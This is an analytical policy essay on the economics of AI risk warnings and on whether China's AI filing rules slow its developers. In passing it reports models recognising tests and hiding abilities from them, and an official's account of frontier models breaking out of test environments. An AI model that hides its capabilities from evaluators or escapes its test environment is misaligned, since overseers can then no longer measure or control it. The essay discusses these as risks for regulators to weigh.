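Forecasters describe a warning system with three numbers. The base rate is the share of all cases in which harm occurs. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that also trigger one. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of warnings that prove false, which can be far higher.

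Suppose a cloud company is about to offer its customers 1,000 new AI agents. Fifty of them (5%) are flawed, and each flawed agent will cost customers 100 million yuan. Delaying an agent for repairs costs 10 million yuan and prevents the whole loss. The company's warning system has a hit rate of 80%, so it catches 40 of the 50 flawed agents.

| What the company does | Agents delayed | Flawed agents released | Average cost per agent (million yuan) |
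|---|---|---|---|
| Never delays | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Always delays | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows warnings, false alarm rate 10% | 135 | 10 | 2.35 |
| Follows warnings, false alarm rate 40% | 420 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Has perfect warnings | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a false alarm rate of 10%, 40 of the 135 delayed agents are flawed, so an agent that triggers a warning has a 30% chance of causing harm, above the 10% threshold. With a false alarm rate of 40%, the company delays 420 agents to catch the same 40, and the chance of harm after a warning falls to 9.5%, below the threshold. The company would then do better to ignore the warnings, and would save money by not buying the system.

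The break-even point follows from a condition in Stephenson (2025), *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. It equals the hit rate times the odds of harm (0.05/0.95) times (L − C)/C, which here is 0.8 × 0.053 × 9, or about 38%.

### When the loss is larger

Now keep everything the same but raise the loss that a flawed agent causes.

| Loss (million yuan) | Never delaying | Always delaying | Following warnings, false alarm rate 10% | Break-even false alarm rate |
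|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.35 | 38% |
| 150 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.85 | 59% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 3.35 | 80% |
| 400 | 20 | 10 | 5.35 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 11.35 | none |

As the loss from each flawed agent rises to 200 million yuan, the company can tolerate more false alarms. Above that, delaying every agent is cheaper than delaying none, so the warning system is worth using only if it costs less than delaying them all. At 1,000 million yuan it costs more, because the ten flawed agents it misses cost as much as delaying all 1,000, and its own delays add to that. If a harm is both fairly common and very expensive, the sensible policy is a permanent safeguard.

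Warnings are more useful against disasters that are expensive and rare. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 is flawed, but the flaw costs 5 billion yuan. The threshold for acting falls to 0.2%. Out of 10,000 agents, the same system (80% hits, 10% false alarms) catches eight of the ten flawed ones and raises 999 false alarms. That is about 125 false alarms for each real one, compared with fewer than three in the original example. Using the system still costs an average of 2 million yuan per agent, against 5 million for doing nothing. An official who abandons a warning system because nearly all its warnings were false may therefore be making an expensive mistake.

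Stephenson cautions that hit rates usually fall as events become more extreme, and that if losses stay within some limit, a system for vanishingly rare events lowers the average loss only if it warns much less often than the events occur. But the average loss may be the wrong thing to minimise. In an example with a month of daily frost warnings, a false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23% gave the lowest loss for an unusually bad month. A government that mainly fears the worst outcome should accept more false alarms than one that wants to save money on average. A guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, explains that forecasters may deliberately over-predict fog at airports because missing one is so costly.

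The right threshold also depends on who receives the warning. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. One rain forecast was valuable to users with a ratio of about 0.3 but worthless to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. The reported notices against OpenClaw at Chinese banks are consistent with this, since a bank has more to lose than a student with a laptop. Neither can tell from a phrase like "relatively high security risks" whether the danger has passed their own threshold, but they could tell from a rough probability.

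### What weather forecasters have and AI regulators lack

A weather service can work out the base rate from decades of records. No such record exists for the worst AI harms, yet whether a warning is worth acting on can depend entirely on the base rate. If 1% of the cloud company's agents are flawed instead of 5%, doing nothing costs 1 million yuan per agent and following the same warnings costs 1.27 million. The warning system is worth having at 5% but not at 1%, and the company may not know which rate it faces.

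The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks among the main gaps in the evidence. The report is an assessment by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The share of real dangers that tests catch is also uncertain, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

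The arithmetic also assumes that losses can be averaged over many cases. A company that loses money on ten agents can offset the loss with savings on the other 990, but a country can't average out a disaster from which it doesn't recover. In Stephenson's calculation the frost warnings were independent of one another, but AI failures are not. A few models support applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues point out that one fault can spread through all of them. Stephenson notes that dependence between events generally makes the total loss more variable, which is another reason to worry more about the worst outcomes than about the average.

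Precautions may also come too late. An agent acts by itself, so people have less time to step in before a failure does damage. If a quarter of the company's correct warnings arrive after the damage, its real hit rate falls to 60%, and the average cost rises from 2.35 to at least 3.25 million yuan. If a precaution prevents only half of the loss, the probability at which it is worth taking doubles, to 20% in the original example.

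Unlike weather forecasters, regulators depend on information that developers can hide. Suppose a company pays a fine of 5 million yuan for a fault it reports and 20 million for a hidden fault that officials discover. If officials discover one in five hidden faults, hiding one costs 4 million on average, which is less than reporting it. Cutting the fine for prompt reports to 3 million would make reporting cheaper. The lighter penalties that Chinese rules allow for timely reporting therefore make sense as a way to get better information, as well as being kinder to companies. If concealment halves the hit rate to 40%, the cost of following warnings rises to 4.15 million, only slightly less than the cost of having no system.

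How people respond to a warning also depends on how accurate earlier warnings were. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, adapted the cost-loss model to include people who stop heeding warnings after false alarms. They remark that the villagers in the fable, who ignored the third cry after two false ones, seem not to have weighed costs against benefits, since losing the flock would be far worse than walking up the hill. If users ignore half of the cloud company's warnings, the average cost rises to about 3.7 million yuan, although the system works as well as before. Some of the false alarms that the formula justifies for a rare disaster will therefore be more expensive than it estimates, because they reduce trust in later warnings.

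### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The cost-loss model leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. David Collingridge described the problem with waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

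Chinese arguments for early regulation tend to use only half of Collingridge's point. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that now is the best time to act because AI is still malleable, while recognising that bad governance could stifle innovation. But if Collingridge was right, regulators know least about which rules AI needs while it is still malleable, so acting early is not enough to justify any particular rule.

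Collingridge didn't think better prediction would solve this, and preferred decisions that people could correct cheaply if they proved wrong, with low fixed costs and several options still open. He found the opposite in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which had long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI partly resembles them, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and runs in specialised data centres. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a reactor. It is harder to undo what others have built on the model, such as a hospital's reorganisation of its staff around it.

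Genus and Stirling also report criticism of Collingridge. Some scholars think he drew too sharp a line between early and late control, when much of what shapes a technology happens in between. He never explained who counts as affected by a technology or how those people should get a say.

The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the tension between knowledge and control as more than a matter of timing, and other scholars have put more weight on uncertainty itself. The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report is closer to that view. Policymakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems improve from month to month while a major law takes years, and developers keep much of the relevant evidence, including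 internal test results, to themselves.

An early rule can go wrong. For example, some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a model below the training threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

Events have also shown the risk of waiting. Using evidence from before December 2025, the experts judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control permanently. By September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC had described frontier models breaking out of their test environments. Such an escape is far from a permanent loss of control, but a regulator who had relied on the experts' assessment would have had only months to adjust.

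### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the choice between acting and waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If so, it would damage every sector using it, in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. Society doesn't know at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

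In their solution, a sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output today > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss if the sector is stuck with it.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. This is the cost-loss rule again, where waiting is the precaution, its cost is the output a sector gives up, and the right-hand side is the expected loss that waiting avoids.

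Acemoglu and Lensman work an example with a 20% initial chance of a disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. With these numbers, the formula gives no adoption for about 18 years, because the gain is still too small and a disaster too likely. After 20 quiet years, the probability of a disaster is down to 8%, and 3% of sectors should have switched. Adoption should then accelerate, reaching 29% of sectors after 30 years and 78% after 40.

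If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because faster growth also makes the possible damage grow faster, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters. This holds only when the damage exceeds the technology's benefits. If the damage is smaller, adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

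Without government intervention, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax based on the harm each sector could cause would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set it.

Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and ask readers to treat it with caution. That caution applies more to the numbers than to the logic. The 20% is a guess, set at twice the median guess in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The assumed damage is also very large, since even the least dangerous sector would lose as much as it produces. If the assumed harm from a restaurant chatbot were smaller, that sector could start using AI much sooner, as Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis of small damages allows.

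They also assume that society learns about a technology at the same speed whether everybody uses it or nobody does. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That's plausible for disinformation, but much less so for faults that show up only in real use, like the excessive permissions people gave OpenClaw. If nobody uses a technology for 18 years, the lack of a disaster in that time is little evidence that it's safe.

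Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, address this question with a model in which people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Scaling up reveals dangers but may be irreversible, while waiting is safer but delays the gains. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that the public does at least as well under this limit as if the regulator ran the technology with its own information, even when the company knows more and cares less about harm to others. Under their assumptions, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to keep at every later stage. But to set the cap, the regulator needs its own estimates of the dangers and the gains.

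### What delay costs

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology is about 11% more productive than the old one by the time the first sector adopts it. People who lived through those 18 years have lost that output for good. If the technology also helps researchers find medicines, some patients will have died waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman count the lost output and still favour delay, so a critic who finds them too cautious has to dispute their estimates of harm or argue that there are ways to prevent it that sacrifice less output. They accept the second possibility, writing that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

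In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the effects of delaying development at a single frontier laboratory. In one scenario, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. By then its computing power has grown, so development needs a smaller share and the rest can go to safety. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

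That price depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the cheapest version of the plan costs customers only 4.1%. If it is much less productive, the laboratory can't both keep the danger below a fixed limit and meet a deadline for catching up. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan's figures are better for comparing policies than for predicting what will happen.

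A rule can also impose costs before anyone enforces it. Gans (2024), in a paper on the best speed for adopting AI, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Implants are very different from chatbots, and patents are only one measure of innovation. Still, the finding suggests that a vague threat of punishment can discourage innovation, so a regulator who leaves C out of the calculation because a rule hasn't yet taken effect is probably underestimating the cost.

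### Sandboxes and thresholds

Regulatory sandboxes like the ones TC260 proposes are meant to let regulators gather evidence from real use while the stakes are still small, without exposing the whole public. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, gives this a theoretical basis. It recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, and compares this combination to existing sandboxes. TC260's exemption from liability should also give participants less reason to hide faults.

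Small sandbox trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 100 users will miss the problem about nine times in ten. Regulators would need around 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a trial that large is close to a launch. Sandboxes are better suited to finding common faults and faults that experts can trigger on purpose.

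Acemoglu and Lensman use the same word for a different policy, in which low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and high-risk ones wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation when companies bear only part of the harm. It has an advantage over a uniform tax because it can change the order in which sectors adopt. A uniform tax only delays everyone, so the first to adopt may still be a company that profits from a product that is ruinous for others.

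Capability thresholds let developers postpone the cost of precautions until there is a specific reason for them. A developer promises in advance to strengthen security and monitor more closely if a model reaches a certain ability, such as giving a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Developers can also set an alert somewhat below the dangerous level, which in cost-loss terms means accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses and more time to prepare.

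Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution, either because they saw such an early alert or because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They acted without proof of danger, which is justified under the cost-loss rule when the possible loss is very large.

Thresholds settle in advance when to act, before commercial pressure builds up, and they place almost no burden on developers of weaker models. But a threshold works only if a test can detect the ability in question, and a model that recognises the test may hide that ability. Most companies' policies also lack the kind of numerical limit on acceptable risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide how much remaining risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check that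 last decision before a model is released.

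## Do China's requirements slow its AI developers?

In the cost-loss model, a government must know what a precaution costs to judge whether it is worth taking. Nobody has measured that cost for China's AI rules. Companies complain about the rules and some products have reached Chinese users late, yet Chinese labs have come close to the best American models. Each of these facts is weaker evidence of the rules' effect than it appears.

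### What it takes to file

In 2023, when the rules were new, companies mainly complained of confusion. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* quotes an employee handling registration at a software company as saying that regulators still weren't clear about what they wanted. It also cites a news article reporting that registration took two to three months and that one employee contacted officials almost three times a week.

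By March 2026 companies could buy help with generative AI filings. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Nick Corvino posed as a student startup that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen model and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for quotes. They wanted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to write the documents. One promised to finish in 15 working days and told Corvino to expect a review of about four months. Reviews typically take two to five months, and a company that fails may have to start again, which can delay its launch by up to a year. The safety report alone runs to more than 100 pages. One seller, who had a reason to make the work sound difficult, said that companies in some industries need over 500 pages of documents.

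The wait costs a small company far more than the fee. A startup that spends 500,000 yuan a month on salaries and computing would spend 2 million yuan during a four-month review, 25 times the highest quote on Taobao. Not all of that money is lost, because the startup can keep improving its product or sell it abroad in the meantime. But a competitor that filed earlier has four months to win over the startup's customers.

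Local officials can shorten the wait. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing's city government said it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The figures are the city's own, but four months matches what the Taobao seller quoted. If guidance alone halved the time, much of the delay came from companies not knowing what reviewers wanted. Officials can fix that without weakening any safety requirement. But the companies that got guidance may have been better prepared to begin with.

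Corvino found that a five-person team faces the same filing requirements as Alibaba, which had 67 products and algorithms registered. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* cites an estimate that smaller companies and startups make up 44.2% of the companies that have filed algorithms. Small companies evidently can file, but the estimate doesn't count those that gave up.

Filing can help developers recover some of their costs, because many cities require it for grants and computing subsidies, which can reach millions of yuan. Shanghai helps pay for rented computing power, calls to other companies' models, and training data, according to a 2026 notice from its economy and informatization commission. But Corvino notes that cities often reserve support for local, first-time filers with models above a minimum size. The money also arrives only after the wait to complete filing, by which time some startups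 will have run out of funds.

A company that builds an app directly on a model somebody else has filed can use a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local CAC office. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in August 2026 say the app usually still qualifies if the company writes prompts or connects its documents to the model. Substantial retraining can turn the app into a separate service that needs its own filing, but no published rule defines "substantial". A startup that has fine-tuned an open model may have to ask which procedure applies.

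Large companies complain too. When Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. It said it couldn't be sure that officials would always find it compliant, and that the consequences could be "significant legal, financial and operational", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times report. The warning shows that Zhipu's lawyers took the rules seriously, but a prospectus is a poor guide to the size of the burden. A company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out but rarely for exaggerating one.

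Companies may be spending less than full compliance would cost, so strict enforcement of the data rules would raise their costs. On 6 December 2026 Lianhe Zaobao reported that police had inspected AI services that had already filed or registered, and found problems with the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the inspected companies. Over 200 services hadn't met the state's basic cybersecurity grading requirements. The police bureau added that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove safety, and that most operators concentrate on reducing wrong output from their models.

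### What the filing figures can show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes its totals every two months, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Subtracting the 2025 additions from the end-of-2025 totals gives the totals for the end of 2024.

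| Date | Services filed | New filings per month since previous date | Apps registered | New registrations per month since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | | 105 | |
| June 2025 | 439 | 23 | 233 | 21 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 52 | 435 | 34 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 | 27 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 | 89 |

The CAC and its local offices now handle far more applications than in early 2025, so they aren't limiting the industry to a fixed number of launches. But the CAC's announcements count only successful applications. They leave out refusals, withdrawals and the average wait, which would show whether the requirements slow developers.

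Enforcement probably explains part of the recent rise in registrations. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI abuses, with unfiled and unregistered products as a priority. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the lawyers on Mondaq. Registrations then rose from 27 a month in the first half of the year to 89 a month after June. Some of the new entries are probably products already in use, whose owners registered after seeing officials act against others.

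People are still founding AI companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. In the same period, only 240 services completed filing and 163 apps completed registration. The filing list therefore covers a small part of the industry, but the gap doesn't show how many companies the rules kept out, since many of the 55,000 probably sell to other businesses, do research or have nothing to launch yet.

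### Products that waited

Apple is the best-known case of a late launch. Its Apple Intelligence features reached American users in October 2024, but Apple completed their filing in China only on 8 July 2026, according to *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. In mid-October the features had still not launched there, although the industry ministry had added filing numbers to the permits of several iPhones, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports. Apple's filing number includes the digits 20250616. If they are a date, the authorities had the application for about a year before the filing was complete.

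Regulation only partly explains why Apple's AI features were delayed in China. To comply with Chinese rules, Apple planned to use models from Alibaba and Baidu, so it also had to negotiate with them and rebuild the product. Apple is a foreign company in the middle of a trade dispute, so its experience is weak evidence of how the rules affect a startup in Shenzhen. The delay may even have helped Chinese phone makers, which for many months did not have to compete with Apple's AI features at home.

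The New York Times reports that Chinese carmakers expected approval for certain self-driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. Regulators slowed the approvals after three university students died in a March 2025 crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. This delay came from the regulation of cars, and officials had a fatal crash as evidence of the risk.

Chinese developers may have avoided the most burdensome rule when officials narrowed it in 2023. The draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. This would have set developers back by months, because early Chinese models learned partly from foreign open models, and through them from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The final version, issued that July, applied the controls only to services open to the public. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba,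 told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. The national standard that companies follow when they file later added a milder limit on training data.

### Close to the frontier, and short of chips

Chinese start-ups closed much of the gap with the American leaders in summer 2026, with models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. They still trail in some areas. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* cites an American and British government analysis that rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber abilities.

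Investors aren't discouraged either. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

This evidence rules out the claim that Chinese regulation has crippled the industry, but the same labs might have been further ahead without it.

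A shortage of advanced chips caused by American export controls may be another reason for any remaining gap. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), four specialists describe Chinese AI, three of them after visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July for the Asia Society. Alvin Wang Graylin found that labs now treat the shortage as a condition to manage and no longer as a crisis. Practitioners put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the international leaders, so labs still train their best models mostly on Nvidia hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. Their engineers also spend extra time adapting models to Chinese chips.

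The labs also told Graylin that they already find regulation burdensome, and they generally treat safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority of their own. Several argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power will cut corners on testing.

The people Graylin met had reasons to stress chips, because they most often asked the United States to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, and criticising Beijing to foreign visitors is risky. This makes their complaint about domestic rules more credible, though they gave no figure for the burden. The New York Times also calls access to chips the industry's main concern, with regulation as an added constraint.

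The best argument that the rules burden developers little comes from the October 2025 *Science* article on the exemptions for research and open release, by a team led by Zhu Yue, an assistant professor of law at Tongji University in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) summarises the article as finding that even posting a model on GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing. The six pillars of the system Zhu's team described also include specialised internet courts and gradual product rollouts, such as road tests for driverless cars. The team concluded that the system had been notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while containing the risks.

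The exemption lets a frontier lab train a model, publish it to the world and learn from foreign developers while its Chinese chatbot waits for approval. Graylin points out that Chinese users pay little for text chatbots, so the labs' growth comes increasingly from customers abroad. A few months' delay at home therefore costs a Chinese lab less income than a similar delay in the United States would cost an American lab.

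"Notably effective" is still a judgement about legal design, since Zhu's team had no comparison with a China that regulated differently. The co-authors from AI companies also had a stake in the answer. The exemption is incomplete in practice, because a lab that plans to offer one model both as open weights and as a Chinese chatbot will choose its training data with the chatbot's examination in mind. The rule about public services therefore also affects research.

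Kristy Loke, one of the Asia Society's four specialists, makes a related argument based on the models Chinese companies have released. Loke says that since 2023 the State Council has wanted regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation, and that models such as DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared under those rules. The timing of regulation makes this evidence hard to interpret. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes policy as swinging between growth and control since 2017, with officials loosening restrictions from 2022 so that companies could catch up. If officials tighten the rules when the industry is strong and relax them when it is weak, strict rules and good models will appear together even if the rules do harm.

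### A government that wants faster adoption

In January 2026 Xi compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, and warned in the same speech that it must not "spiral out of control". Under the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council launched on 26 August 2025, China aims for more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, according to a market report by the brokerage analysts Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025).

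The share of China's population using generative AI rose by 25.2 percentage points in one year, reaching 42.8% at the end of 2025. That was 602 million people, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*. Among major large and medium-sized companies, AI use had passed 30% by July 2026, according to the industry ministry, cited in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Neither statistic measures exactly what the AI Plus targets measure, so they can't show whether the country is on schedule to meet them.

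The targets include agents, which CNCERT and the security ministry warned about during the OpenClaw craze. An official who must help reach 70% by 2027 has a strong reason to prefer a list of precautions to a ban. Graylin reports that regional leaders are assessed on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A city official who speeds up a startup's filing can expect credit for jobs and innovation, and will be blamed only if the product later causes a scandal.

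Officials mostly handle the conflict by keeping a rule while reducing the burden on companies that try to comply. Beijing's filing guidance does this, as do draft rules that the National Data Administration published in November 2026. The draft rules would treat a company's reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or cancelling its liability for what its model produces, etnet reported. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times that China doesn't want strict rules, "especially hard law", to damage companies' incentives to innovate.

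This approach leaves a lot to officials' discretion, which makes the cost unpredictable. A company may run an unregistered app for a year without trouble and then lose it in the first week of an enforcement campaign. That risk can matter more to an investor than the filing fee.

The most explicit official request for slower AI adoption concerns jobs. In an 18-point plan, the State Council's General Office asks for caution with AI in labour-intensive industries (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). It also encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to set an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers and help them retrain. Some AI projects would need an assessment of their effect on employment. These measures could slow the use of AI in factories and call centres more than filing does, but they are unrelated to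 whether a model is controllable.

### When the state is the customer

Governments can also speed developers up by buying from them. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied this in China's facial-recognition industry in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and linked them to facial-recognition companies. They also added more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, such as protests, from a database of news reports.

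Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. Unrest and police spending might both rise for some other reason, such as a local economic shock, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Weather affects whether people gather in the street but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. The technology also seemed to reduce unrest. In places that had bought more of it, weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest.

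The economists found that companies released about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a contract than before. The increase included products for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. Facial-recognition companies without contracts didn't measurably suffer.

Contracts that follow unrest are useful for this comparison because a protest in a city has little to do with how inventive a company is. But the authorities chose which companies to hire and may have picked ones that were about to grow anyway. Counting software products also gives a minor update the same weight as a breakthrough.

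The finding is weak evidence of how much regulation burdens developers of language models, because a contract gives a company money while a filing requirement takes up its time. The benefits of a contract may not transfer to language models either. Police forces own huge collections of video that no private company could gather, and a company that trains its software on them can use the improved version in shops or phones. Language models learn mainly from text, much of it public, and part of the state's role is to restrict which text companies can use. Political control also affects the two products differently. The police and a shopping centre both want a camera that recognises faces accurately, but a chatbot that avoids political subjects is less useful to some of its customers.

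The closest parallel may be the market for compliance services. Chinese companies such as RealAI and BotSmart sell testing, filtering and monitoring to developers that need to file, so the rules create paying customers for safety technology. BotSmart puts the Chinese AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and expects it to reach 242 billion by 2028, but Corvino considers the figures inflated. These companies also have little reason to look for dangers that the required tests don't cover, because they are paid to get models through those tests.

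### The AI law that hasn't arrived

A few months after ChatGPT's release, the State Council announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina (August 2023). The law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan left it out and referred more vaguely to legislative work for AI's healthy development, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025). Many observers concluded that China had paused work on the law.

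Officials had little immediate need for a single AI law. The CAC could already regulate chatbots through the Interim Measures, and ministries can revise such rules much faster than the legislature can amend a statute. Some scholars also prefer rules that are tailored to each use of AI and change as that use changes. This preference resembles Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to correct. An early law might have locked in the wrong definitions just as the main concern was shifting from chatbots to agents.

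On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance on AI disputes, which lawyers summarise on Mondaq. Under the guidance, a company is liable for harm from AI only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter standard, and judges should consider which precautions were technically possible. Developers who give away open-source code and disclose its functions and risks may escape some liability. The court also asks judges to tolerate failure in innovation. Together, these provisions probably lower the legal risk for careful developers.

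Meanwhile, two groups of scholars have kept writing draft laws. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has produced several versions of a Model Law. In spring 2026 AI Safety in China described the academy's outline for version 4.0, which would require developers of foundation models to manage "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The same duties would apply to agents. Xi's three instruments would then become legal obligations for the companies that build the models. The other group, formed around the China University of Political Science and Law, wants a similar framework, with accountability for extreme risks.

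Duties that cover a model's whole life would probably apply to models that companies never release, which the present rules largely don't cover. They would also narrow the research exemption that Zhu's team praised in *Science*. The two positions are compatible if the duties apply only to the most capable models and not to ordinary research, but the outline doesn't specify a threshold.

On 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law, ITHome reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster progress on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

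Wang Ruomeng's plans aim to limit the burden on developers. New rules would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. According to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, companies would in return get transition periods, guidance and trial schemes for each sector, and officials would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit. A single law could save companies money if it settled questions such as how much retraining requires a new filing.

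### The missing comparison

No country has China's engineers, market, industrial subsidies and chip shortage without its AI rules, so researchers have no clean comparison for measuring how much the rules slow developers. The United States has lighter rules, but its labs also have more chips, so researchers can't tell how much regulation contributes to a gap between American and Chinese models. Comparing Chinese AI before and after the rules doesn't separate the effects of regulation and chip shortages either. Washington imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, and the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, so both affected the same companies during the same boom.

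Comparisons inside China would be more useful. Counting the days between the release of each open model's weights and the approval of the Chinese service built on it would give a fair estimate of the delay. Researchers could also compare startups in Beijing, where reviews have become faster, with similar startups in cities where reviews stayed slow. If the Beijing startups began launching more products, the difference would indicate how much a two-month wait reduces launches. Both studies would be much easier if the CAC published application dates and refusals.

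Even good data on delays would leave out the products that nobody tried to build. A founder who hears about a four-month review may sell software to factories instead of building a chatbot for the public. The statistics would still show a new AI company and progress towards China's AI Plus targets.

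## Can a state control models whose weights are public?

Chinese labs can post a model's weights online without filing. Anyone who downloads them has a working copy that neither the lab nor the government can reach.

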